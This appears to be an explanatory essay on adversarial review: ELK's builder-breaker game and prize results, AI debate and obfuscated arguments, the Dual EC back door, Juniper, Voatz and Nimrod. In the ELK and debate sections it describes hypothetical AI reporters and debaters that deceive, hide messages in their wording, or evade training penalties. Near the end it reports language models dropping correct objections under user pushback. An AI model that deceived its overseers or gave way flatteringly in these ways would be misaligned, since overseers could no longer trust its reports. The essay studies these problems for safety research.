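"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of those actions may let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the pictures correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is how to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's information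 to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

People can label only the scenes they understand. In those scenes, a reporter that accurately translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same right answers as one that has learned to work out what a person watching the video would believe. Christiano and colleagues call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when people need the reporter to be right.

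The game has two roles, and one researcher can play both. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may argue that the situation is implausible or contradicts itself. If that argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another situation; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. Here are some of the rounds, slightly simplified.

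| The builder's proposal | The breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand | The human simulator gives the same answers in all of them |
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the scenes truthfully | The reporter simulates a very thorough person, who would spot those tricks but not one based on physics that no human knows |
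| Use AI assistants to extend human knowledge | Ordinary training may learn some facts with much less computation than any method people can follow, so the predictor still knows more |
| Search directly for the model of the world that helps people predict best | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people cannot use it to answer the question |
| Penalise a reporter that would also work with many other predictors | The reporter recognises its own predictor and deliberately talks nonsense when connected to any other |

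The first four proposals are all attempts to improve the training data. Each handles the previous counterexample but fails on a slightly different one. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough and that training would also need some built-in preference for the honest reporter. The failed repairs were useful because their pattern showed which class of weakness the researchers were facing.

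A breaker's counterexample counts only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. Both players may leave details vague to save time, but they must be able to supply them when asked, and a counterexample that the breaker cannot make precise does not count.

### What 197 proposals showed

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a method that handled every counterexample already published, even if a new one could defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that the centre had not already considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break.

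Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the centre judged an early batch of 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. According to its *ELK prize results*, the final total was 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, and nobody won the top prize.

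One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be more useful for this than guesses about what a person believes. But the reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words, without telling the truth about the diamond. Proposals that failed against this simple trick could get only an honourable mention.

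Other entrants had anticipated this counterexample. They removed the reporter's choice of words, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers, and required its answers to be consistent with one another. The centre then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter hides its message in answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. An entrant could ban irrelevant questions, but people also can't check whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and that is the question that matters most. Proposals that reached this stage won prizes.

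Another entrant, Sam Marks, wanted to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster in each of a series of thefts. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", while the honest reporter's answer stays the same. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change to the predictor but a large change to what it describes, so the penalty could fall on the honest reporter.

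The contest is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable than 197 failures might suggest. The centre found that most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered, so the attempts were far from independent. It also ran the contest for only a couple of months, and it admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards. The problem is a clear case of "nobody has a fix yet", and the centre did not claim to have shown that no solution exists. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case is possible at perhaps 50%, and he and his colleagues wrote that if there was a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured it. The centre was still working on the problem in 2026, trying to develop a mathematical way of explaining how neural networks behave.

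### Should a repair have to work in the worst case?

The builder loses a round as soon as the breaker finds one possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method fails. Christiano and colleagues defend this rule because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the rule makes research faster, since they can test an idea on a simple imaginary case in an afternoon instead of building a system and waiting for results.

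They report that many machine-learning researchers are sceptical of such theory because it lacks good feedback and is only loosely connected to real risks. Optimists also have reasons to think a worst-case solution may be unnecessary. A reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones honestly, or people might need only weaker AI systems that they can still supervise, which could then help to solve the rest of the problem. If either is right, the builder may be rejecting methods that would have worked in practice.

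*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* settles part of this dispute by separating cases with an adversary from cases without one. If an adversary is looking for a failure, the failure's rarity hardly matters. Suppose one file in a million makes the signing server skip the second approval. A dishonest developer will search for that file, though honest developers may never upload it. If there is no adversary, the failure's frequency matters. The essay places AI training in this second group because the training process is not aimed at producing a dangerous system. If half of the systems it might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about 50%.

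By this standard, the breaker's dishonest reporters are a weaker objection than they first appear. Training does not deliberately select the human simulator, and showing that it could produce one does not show how often it would. But the vault's AI searches through a huge number of possible actions for those that seem to keep the diamond safe. If the reporter has a blind spot, that search will tend to find it, much as a dishonest developer would. It is therefore reasonable to ask how likely training is to produce a flawed reporter, but not to assume that a flawed reporter is safe because it would be wrong only in rare situations.

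### Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that understand a subject better than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI that writes a large piece of software and a second that looks for faults in it. The second AI says that a particular function gives a wrong result. The two then narrow the disagreement step by step until it concerns only which version of a library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

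In their 2020 post *Debate update* (cited here from BlueDot Narrated's audio version), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate with human judges and debaters and repairing various faults in the rules. But they also found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for this serious problem, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

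Suppose, for example, that Alice says a certain 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly show that the number is not prime, but his test does not reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. Under the original rules, Bob has to choose the false claim for further debate, then the false part of that claim, and so on. With ten claims a round and six rounds, an opponent who can only guess will find the error about once in a million debates.

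This objection is to the principle of the design. The original theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the error. Without that assumption, making Bob somewhat cleverer doesn't help.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the first theoretical repair, "doubly-efficient" debate. A debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check, rather than break the question down step by step. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For large problems, this length defeats the purpose of debate, which was to let people check a small part of a long argument.

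### How prover-estimator debate works

The newer repair keeps the step-by-step method but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one for further debate and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, a human judges the small claim that remains.

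In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but Alice's main claim has no chance, because it needs all ten to be true. Bob's answer therefore agrees with the result of his quick test.

To see why Alice can't profit, suppose that a human checks the chosen range at once. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. If she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, her average gain is:

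0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high gives the same average. Alice knows that Bob is uncertain, but she can't show that he is wrong.

Bob might also lie by giving low probabilities to true claims. An honest Alice can pursue his largest error from round to round. Eventually Bob has to contradict his earlier estimate, or the human contradicts him. The stakes rise each round, so her win at that point outweighs all her earlier losses.

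### What the theorem assumes

The repair requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

Suppose that 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies support it. Her claim fails only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong ones is at most 40ε. The chance that ten or more are wrong is therefore at most 40ε / 10 = 4ε, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 60 steps, all of which must be right, has a ρ of 60. If ε is 1%, the chance of failure is at most 4% for Alice's claim but could be as high as 60% for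 the proof.

The main theorem shows that, whatever Bob does, Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d + 1 is the number of rounds, if she is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim correctly. If Alice is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average payoff to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Training that rewards Alice for winning should therefore push her towards correct answers.

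The second part does not need stability. If the only argument Alice can find for a true claim is unstable, she will lose although she is right, but she can't use an unstable argument to profit from a false claim, and this is the better way for a safety method to fail. Stability is still a severe restriction, because many proofs and security arguments fail if a single step is wrong. For example, the claim that nobody can use the signing key outside the server holds only if every possible route is closed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate only for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

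The guarantee also assumes that the human judges the last round correctly and that Alice can answer every smaller claim in her argument. It concerns average payoffs, so a judge may still get an individual debate wrong. The size of Bob's strategy grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the bound is useful only when each round has very few claims. But the new rules improve most on the old ones when ρ is much smaller than q, which is harder to achieve when q is small.

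The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one, because the procedure that constructs him requires the correct answers in advance. The July 2026 version describes training real language models in this way as an open problem and suggests experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also want protocols that can handle systematic human errors and debaters who hide information in the smaller claims.

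The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and joined the three original authors as co-authors. The corrected result is an advance on 2020, when there was no answer to obfuscated arguments, but the abstract's word "mitigate" is more accurate than the title's claim to avoid the problem.

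### Police access to encrypted messages

The dispute over encryption has lasted much longer. Many police forces want a way to read encrypted messages when a court allows it. Many cryptographers object that any such method would also help criminals and hostile governments.

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but still let the authorities listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, explains that two chips exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field before they could communicate. This field held the key to the conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. The government kept a copy of the chip's key, so officials with a wiretap could recover the conversation key and decrypt the call.

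Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, described a way to keep the encryption but disable the authorities' access. The chip tested the access field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one. This takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, attempts on average. The call would then go ahead, but the authorities would find a useless key in the field.

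The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) answered that government researchers had known and accepted that a user willing to invest "substantial time and trouble" could defeat the access feature. It maintained that the design had met its basic objective of giving people very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps, and that it was still the only technology that did so.

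This is a fair reply if the aim was to listen to people who use whatever telephone they are given, but a poor one if it was to catch careful criminals, who have the most reason to make the effort. The checksum was also the easy part to repair, since a user would have needed about four billion attempts to defeat a 32-bit version. But no checksum can stop two people from encrypting a message with their own software before the chip encrypts it again, which is an objection to the principle of the design. The government eventually abandoned the proposal.

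Calls for access returned about twenty years later, and many of the same critics responded. In *Keys Under Doormats*, a report by fifteen specialists including Blaze, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that an access requirement would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s. Many services now use a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. To give the police access, somebody would have to keep the means of reading them. The added complexity would make systems harder to secure, and whoever held the access keys would become a target for capable attackers. In a shorter version for a computing magazine, also titled *Keys Under Doormats*, Neumann adds that the police found new and more effective ways to obtain data after the earlier plans failed.

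The report listed questions that a proposal would have to answer, but it did not prove that safe access is impossible. In a passage that Statewatch's *Keys Under Doormats* quotes, it criticized the lack of "a concrete technical proposal", which was reasonable to ask for.

In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed that each phone store its own passcode in a form that only the manufacturer could decrypt. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer and receive the decrypted one, and the phone would then permanently lock itself against changes. Nobody could use this to read millions of people's messages remotely, so it removes one class of objections. The manufacturer's keys would still be a very valuable target for attackers. Ozzie replied that manufacturers already protect the keys that sign their software updates, which are at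 least as dangerous if stolen.

Critics answered that a company signs updates fairly rarely, whereas police would send requests all the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an impostor fools the staff in one of every 100,000 uses of a key. A company that signs 50 updates a year would expect one failure in 2,000 years. If it also answered 50,000 police requests a year, it would expect one every two years, so the comparison with update keys is less reassuring than it sounds.

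Later in 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging company could silently add an official to a conversation. They argued that messages would remain end-to-end encrypted and that this would be no more intrusive than a traditional wiretap. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other companies, organisations and experts objected in 2019. The proposal avoids weakening the cipher but creates a different weakness, because the app would have to hide a participant from its users, who rely on it to tell them who can read their messages.

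Proponents also dispute the critics' standard. William Barr, then the US attorney general, argued in 2019 that no system is perfectly secure, and that a small increase in risk for ordinary users could be worth accepting if it let the police investigate serious crimes. Barr was treating the danger as a residual risk. His argument is legitimate, but it depends on the increase being small, which the critics deny.

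Part of the dispute can be settled by proof, because a service can't promise that only the sender and recipient can read a message and also let the police read it. Proponents can avoid this contradiction by promising instead that nobody else can read the message without a warrant. But software can check only whether somebody has the right key, not whether a judge has approved its use, so the narrower promise depends on the people who guard the keys in every country that demands access. Nobody has proved that these people must fail, but critics argue that they probably would, and the proposals of 2018 did not change the critics' minds.

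## Weak answers that were accepted as adequate

Reviewers can correctly describe a serious weakness and still fail to protect anyone if the people in charge accept a poor answer. This happened with a voting app, a military aircraft and a random-number generator in a US government standard.

### Dual EC and its two points

Computers need unpredictable numbers to create secret keys. They usually start with a little true randomness and use a generator to stretch it into a long series. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys. In June 2006, NIST published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual EC, came from the NSA, although the standard listed only two NIST employees as authors. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, write that the generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

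Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where "multiplying" a point by a whole number gives another point. The generator also keeps a secret number, s. In each round it multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and P by s to produce the next secret number. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the result.

The danger is that whoever chose the points may know how they are related. For an example using ordinary numbers instead of points, let Q be 7 and P be 21, so that P is 3 times Q. If the secret number is 5, the output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next secret number is 5 × 21 = 105. Anyone who knows the 3 can multiply the output by it to get 3 × 35 = 105, the next secret number, and can then predict everything the generator produces.

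With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the secret by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody can do the equivalent on the curve. The trick therefore works only for somebody who knows d, the number that links P to Q. The real generator also drops 16 bits from each output, which an attacker with d can guess in at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts.

### The objection about bias

Cryptographers raised two objections before NIST published the standard. One was that the output was biased. Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper about this in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko published a stronger attack in May, but NIST made no change.

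In an outside review, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the computer scientist Edward Felten writes that the NSA said the bias in Dual EC's output did not need fixing, and that NIST took its word for it. The NSA's answer had some basis, since Gjøsteen had called the practical impact modest. But NIST required a generator's output to look random, and Dual EC's did not. Comparing the test results with that requirement would have been enough to reject the answer.

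The bias was also easy to fix by dropping more bits from each output. This would have made the back door useless too, because with 64 bits missing instead of 16, an attacker would have had to try up to 18 billion billion possibilities. NIST did not know in 2006 that one change would fix both problems, but if it had insisted on a proper fix for the bias, the smaller problem, it would have closed the back door by accident.

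### The objection about a back door

The more serious objection was that the NSA might know d. In October 2004, John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who knew that private key could use the back door. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way to generate Q and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly.

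In 2005, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the attack to the banking-standards committee where NIST and the NSA were developing a parallel standard. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that existing devices used them and needed certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

NIST therefore kept the NSA's points and added an appendix on how to generate others. Users could derive new points from random data by a published procedure, which let anyone check that the points had not been made from a known d. In a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey said of this option, "As far as we know, nobody actually did this."

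*The basic back door*, a page on the history of Dual EC, quotes the standard's advice to use the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". The standard also required those points in any product that needed government certification. A company that took the safer course of generating its own points would have gone against NIST's advice and lost access to government customers. Anyone who had tried to get such a product certified would have discovered the problem immediately.

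NIST could have given the NSA what it asked for without exposing everyone else. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have recommended a new Q and allowed the NSA's Q as an option for existing devices. Felten suggests that NIST could have chosen the points at random in a public ceremony.

### How NIST explained the mistake

NIST staff told experts advising the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to standardise a generator that could have one. NIST answered the first question honestly, on the basis of its trust in the NSA. But trust in the designer was irrelevant to the second question, which a reviewer could have settled from the mathematics alone.

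In a later talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey lists four causes. NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves. The editing committee ignored or minimized outside criticism. Dual EC had a champion on the committee, who wanted existing products to comply with the standard. NIST also kept poor records. Felten adds that nobody on NIST's staff was an expert in elliptic curves at the time. In one internal draft, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a passage on Dual EC's security and asked for help from somebody who understood the attacks.

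Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022) puts more weight on the NSA's tactics. The agency first took Dual EC to standards bodies with few academic members, so the design reached NIST with some momentum but little public scrutiny. Both accounts can be true, because NIST's weaknesses made it easy to mislead and the NSA had a reason to exploit them.

### Nearly eight more years in the standard

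Ferguson and Dan Shumow described the back door publicly in August 2007. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned people in *Wired* not to use Dual EC, NIST replied that it would not withdraw the algorithm and had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. But anyone who knew them would have kept quiet, so NIST would have lacked evidence even if someone had the numbers.

Many cryptographers thought the matter was over. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, Lange admits assuming, without checking, that NIST had dropped Dual EC. But NIST issued 73 certificates for products containing Dual EC between July 2008 and March 2014, according to the cr.yp.to blog's *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014). Dual EC was also the default generator in a widely used software library from RSA Security. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

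NIST did not advise against Dual EC until September 2013, after newspapers published evidence from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had been weakening encryption standards. *Dual EC DRBG* records that NIST removed the generator from the standard in June 2015.

A former NSA official, Richard George, was still defending the generator in May 2014. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and that "No one has done it yet." Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted such a demonstration the month before. They put their own points into several common software libraries and recovered the generator's secret state from ordinary web connections. This took under three seconds in the easiest case and about three hours in a harder one.

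### Juniper's two safeguards

Another weakness of the optional fix was that a company could choose its own points without showing how. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, did this in 2008 when it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on devices that encrypt traffic between offices. In 2012 an intruder replaced the Q in Juniper's code with a different one. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) compares this to somebody breaking in and changing the locks on a back door after Juniper had already changed them once.

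In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points for Dual EC and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) shows that both statements were wrong. By then, Juniper was shipping software in which an intruder had replaced one of the points, Q. The program was also supposed to run the second generator until a counter of output bytes reached 32, but an earlier step had already set the counter to 32, so the second generator never ran.

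ScreenOS had passed government certification with this fault. The researchers bought a device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted its connections. A simpler test would also have shown that Juniper's answer was wrong. An engineer could have made the second generator produce only zeros and checked whether the device's output changed.

When Juniper discovered the intrusion in 2015, it first restored its original Q. That locked out the intruder, but somebody might still have known the d for Juniper's own point. Juniper has never explained how it chose that point. After press coverage of the researchers' results, it promised to remove Dual EC.

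### A voting app and its critics

Voatz is an American company whose app lets people vote by phone. Several states and counties had tried it in small pilots when three MIT researchers, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, published *The Ballot Is Busted Before the Blockchain* in February 2020. They had reverse-engineered the Android app and built a substitute for the company's server. They reported that someone who controlled a voter's phone could disable the app's defences, see the vote and change it, and that someone who controlled the server could also interfere with votes. Even an eavesdropper who could not decrypt anything might learn how a person had voted, because the size of the encrypted message depended on the choice.

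Voatz replied that the researchers had used a version of the app that was at least 27 versions old and had never connected it to the company's real servers. It also said they had made false assumptions about how the system worked because they had invented a server of their own.

All three could be true without making the findings false. An old version matters only if a later one removed the weakness. The missing connection matters only for some findings. A real server might detect a tampered app, but an eavesdropper can measure the size of a message wherever it is going. Voatz had the source code and could have gone through the findings one at a time, naming the change or the server check that defeated each attack, but in its February statement it attacked the study as a whole.

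The security company Trail of Bits was already making that comparison. Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, which had paid for the pilots, had hired the company in December 2019. Its March 2020 report, *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform*, describes a review of more than 168,000 lines of source code, including server code. Trail of Bits confirmed the issues that MIT had reported and found more.

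There were 79 findings in all, a third of them of high severity. Of these, 31 concerned the system's architecture and operation and 48 were technical. When Trail of Bits checked Voatz's repairs to the technical ones on February 26, it gave these verdicts:

| Result | Technical findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 |
| Partly fixed | 6 |
| Not fixed | 34 |

In March, Voatz added notes on its plans to deal with more of them. The auditors found the code intelligible and almost free of the most common security mistakes. But they had not received all of it and had no running system to test, so they expected that other vulnerabilities remained.

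### Voatz's later defence

In July 2020, Voatz published a longer reply to the MIT study, *A Brief Technical Analysis of Claims Made by Some Researchers from MIT* (2020). Parts of it are much better than the February statement. In response to the finding about message size, Voatz said that newer versions pad messages to similar lengths, and it printed logs to show this. This is the right kind of answer because it names a change that would defeat the attack and offers evidence that others could check.

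Voatz also relied on the receipts it emails to voters, and said more than half of the pilot voters checked theirs. Suppose an attacker alters ten votes and each voter has an independent 50% chance of checking. The chance that none of the ten voters checks is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. This is a strong answer if the attacker can't falsify the receipts, but a voter may well open the receipt on the phone that the attacker controls. Receipts also don't address the finding about eavesdroppers, who can learn a vote without changing it.

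Other parts of Voatz's response are weaker. It called the researchers ideologically motivated and inexperienced. It also accused them of trying and failing to break into its servers in December 2019, although it had complained in February that they never connected. If they did try and then denied it, readers have reason to doubt their honesty, but not to think that the app resists an attack on the phone.

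Voatz added that nobody had ever successfully breached its elections. Trail of Bits had reported that the company could not track the commands its own administrators issued, so it might not have known about a breach. Voatz also said that its system had passed tests at a federally certified laboratory in July. That answers the critics only if the laboratory tried their attacks, which an election official could have checked by asking for the test plan.

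### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It broke up near Kandahar, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The ministry had also hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser. The engineers had listed fire near the duct as a hazard, so somebody had in effect raised the right objection. But when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was both.

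Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The ministry's team accepted the work and later closed the remaining hazards on inadequate grounds. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

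All this reflected a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over thirty years. That record was some evidence that a fatal fire of this kind was rare, but it couldn't show whether the aircraft was well protected or had just been lucky. The safety case was meant to establish which was true, but the people writing it assumed that the aircraft was safe.

Nobody needed hindsight to see that the work was unfinished, although knowing which hazard had killed the crew made the document easier for Haddon-Cave to criticise. Counting the entries marked "open" would have taken a few minutes. An engineer could then have checked the fire hazard by looking at the duct on a real aircraft and asking what would happen if leaking fuel touched it.

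### Six answers to be suspicious of

The weak answers in these cases fall into a few kinds, each of which is sometimes a good answer. The examples below show how engineers might use each kind to defend the signing service, in which two managers must approve each software update.

| Answer | Example | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to a weaker version | "Outsiders can't change the number of approvals", when the objection was about an administrator | The reviewer agrees that the weaker version was the point |
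| Attacking the critic's method | "You tested last year's software" | The engineers show that the fault in the method changes the result |
| Offering an optional fix | "Managers can set a PIN on their keys if they like" | The danger falls only on the people who decline the fix, and they understand it |
| "No known attack" | "Nobody has ever got a malicious update signed" | Capable people have tried, and somebody would have noticed a success |
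| Promising a fix | "The next version will deal with that" | Nobody relies on the design until then, or somebody with authority accepts the risk in the meantime |
| Appealing to authority or compliance | "The chip is certified" | The certifier tested for this weakness, in this configuration |

Replying to a weaker version of an objection is often an innocent mistake. NIST sincerely considered whether the NSA had planted a back door, and OpenAI's account of its "holistic process" answered a question that METR had not asked. Engineers can guard against this by restating the objection in their own words and having the reviewer confirm the restatement before they reply.

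A company can answer an outside critic more quickly and convincingly by testing the objection on its current version than by attacking the critic's method. Such attacks are tempting because they are often correct. Outsiders usually work with old versions and guesses, since the company won't give them anything better. A company has a particularly weak case when it complains that critics didn't see code it withheld.

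An optional fix fails when one person's choice exposes everybody. Suppose each of the ten release managers has a 95% chance of setting a PIN. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one key has no PIN. If that key is stolen, it puts a million customers at risk, and they had no say in whether it had a PIN. The company should make the PIN compulsory. If it can't, it should assess the design as if nobody had a PIN.

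"No known attack" was a weak answer for Dual EC, because cryptographers had already described an attack and lacked only the secret number needed to carry it out, which someone else might have had. The same answer is stronger for a cipher that many experts have tried and failed to break.

A promise to fix a weakness is more useful if it names the person responsible and gives a date, but the objection should stay open until a reviewer has checked the repair. The plans Voatz submitted in March therefore should not have counted as repairs. When officials were deciding that month whether to use the app, 34 technical findings were still unrepaired.

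Nobody can check everything, so some reliance on authority is unavoidable. Whether it is justified depends on whether the authority examined the disputed point and had any reason to mislead. Juniper's certification didn't cover the disputed point. The NSA had a reason to mislead, because it reads other people's communications as well as protecting American ones, and a back door would help it do that. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems but hadn't read the reports, so its independence meant little. Trail of Bits makes a similar point about an August 2019 review of Voatz by the National Cybersecurity Center, which appeared to deal with security but checked only whether the app's features met users' needs. The centre employed no security experts.

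### How AI reviewers respond to a rebuttal

Companies increasingly use language models to review designs, and an engineer who disagrees with a model's objection can tell it so. Kim and Khashabi tested how models respond to such disagreement in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025). They presented the same pair of conflicting answers in two ways: either the model gave one answer and a user then argued for the other, or the model saw both answers together and judged between them.

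The models were more likely to endorse the user's position when it came as a follow-up in conversation than when they saw both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual disagreement swayed the models more than a formal critique did, even when the user gave no reason for it. In a design review, a confident "No, the hardware prevents that" may therefore be enough to make a model drop a correct objection.

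Giving way is not always a mistake, though. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine, and the models changed their answers to agree with the user in about 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. The 44% figure makes giving way look better than it would in a design review, because the researchers argued for the right answer whenever the model had been wrong, and an engineer defending a flawed design won't do that.

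Those models are now old, so a company should test the one it uses. It could take objections it already knows to be true or false, write a good reply to each false one and a plausible but bad reply to each true one, and count how often the model accepts each kind of reply. A model that accepts nearly every reply, or none, is useless as a judge.

Kim and Khashabi's result also suggests an easy precaution. The company can give the objection and the reply to a fresh copy of the model, without saying who wrote which, and ask it to judge them together. This removes the influence of the model's earlier answer and of its tendency to agree with the user. The fresh copy may still accept a mistaken argument because it is long and detailed, so it should also have to cite the evidence that shows the objection is false.

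### How rebuttals change human reviewers' scores

At many scientific conferences, authors can reply to their reviewers before the final decision. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) analyzes over 4,000 reviews and 1,200 replies from a 2018 conference on language technology. The replies had a small but statistically significant effect on the final scores, mainly for borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended much more on their initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

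People therefore seem to have a different weakness from the models. They move towards their colleagues more than they respond to the author. On a red team, one member who accepts a poor answer could lead the others to accept it too, and a good answer might fail to persuade a member whose colleagues are unmoved. But these studies were observational, and the scores alone can't show whether a change was justified. Reviewers may move towards their colleagues because the colleagues have noticed something important.

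*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), by Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture. In its experiment, 108 researchers reviewed a paper. Some saw a flawed version and then a corrected one, while the others saw only the corrected version. If reviewers stuck to their first impressions, the first group's final scores should have been lower, but the experiment found no significant difference. These reviewers could see that the corrected version fixed the flaw, which is easier to judge than an argument that the flaw never existed.

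That difference is a reason to prefer answers that reviewers can check. If the engineers can show that the new server rejects a single approval, reviewers don't have to weigh the engineers' tone or reputation.

### When a bad answer hides a good design

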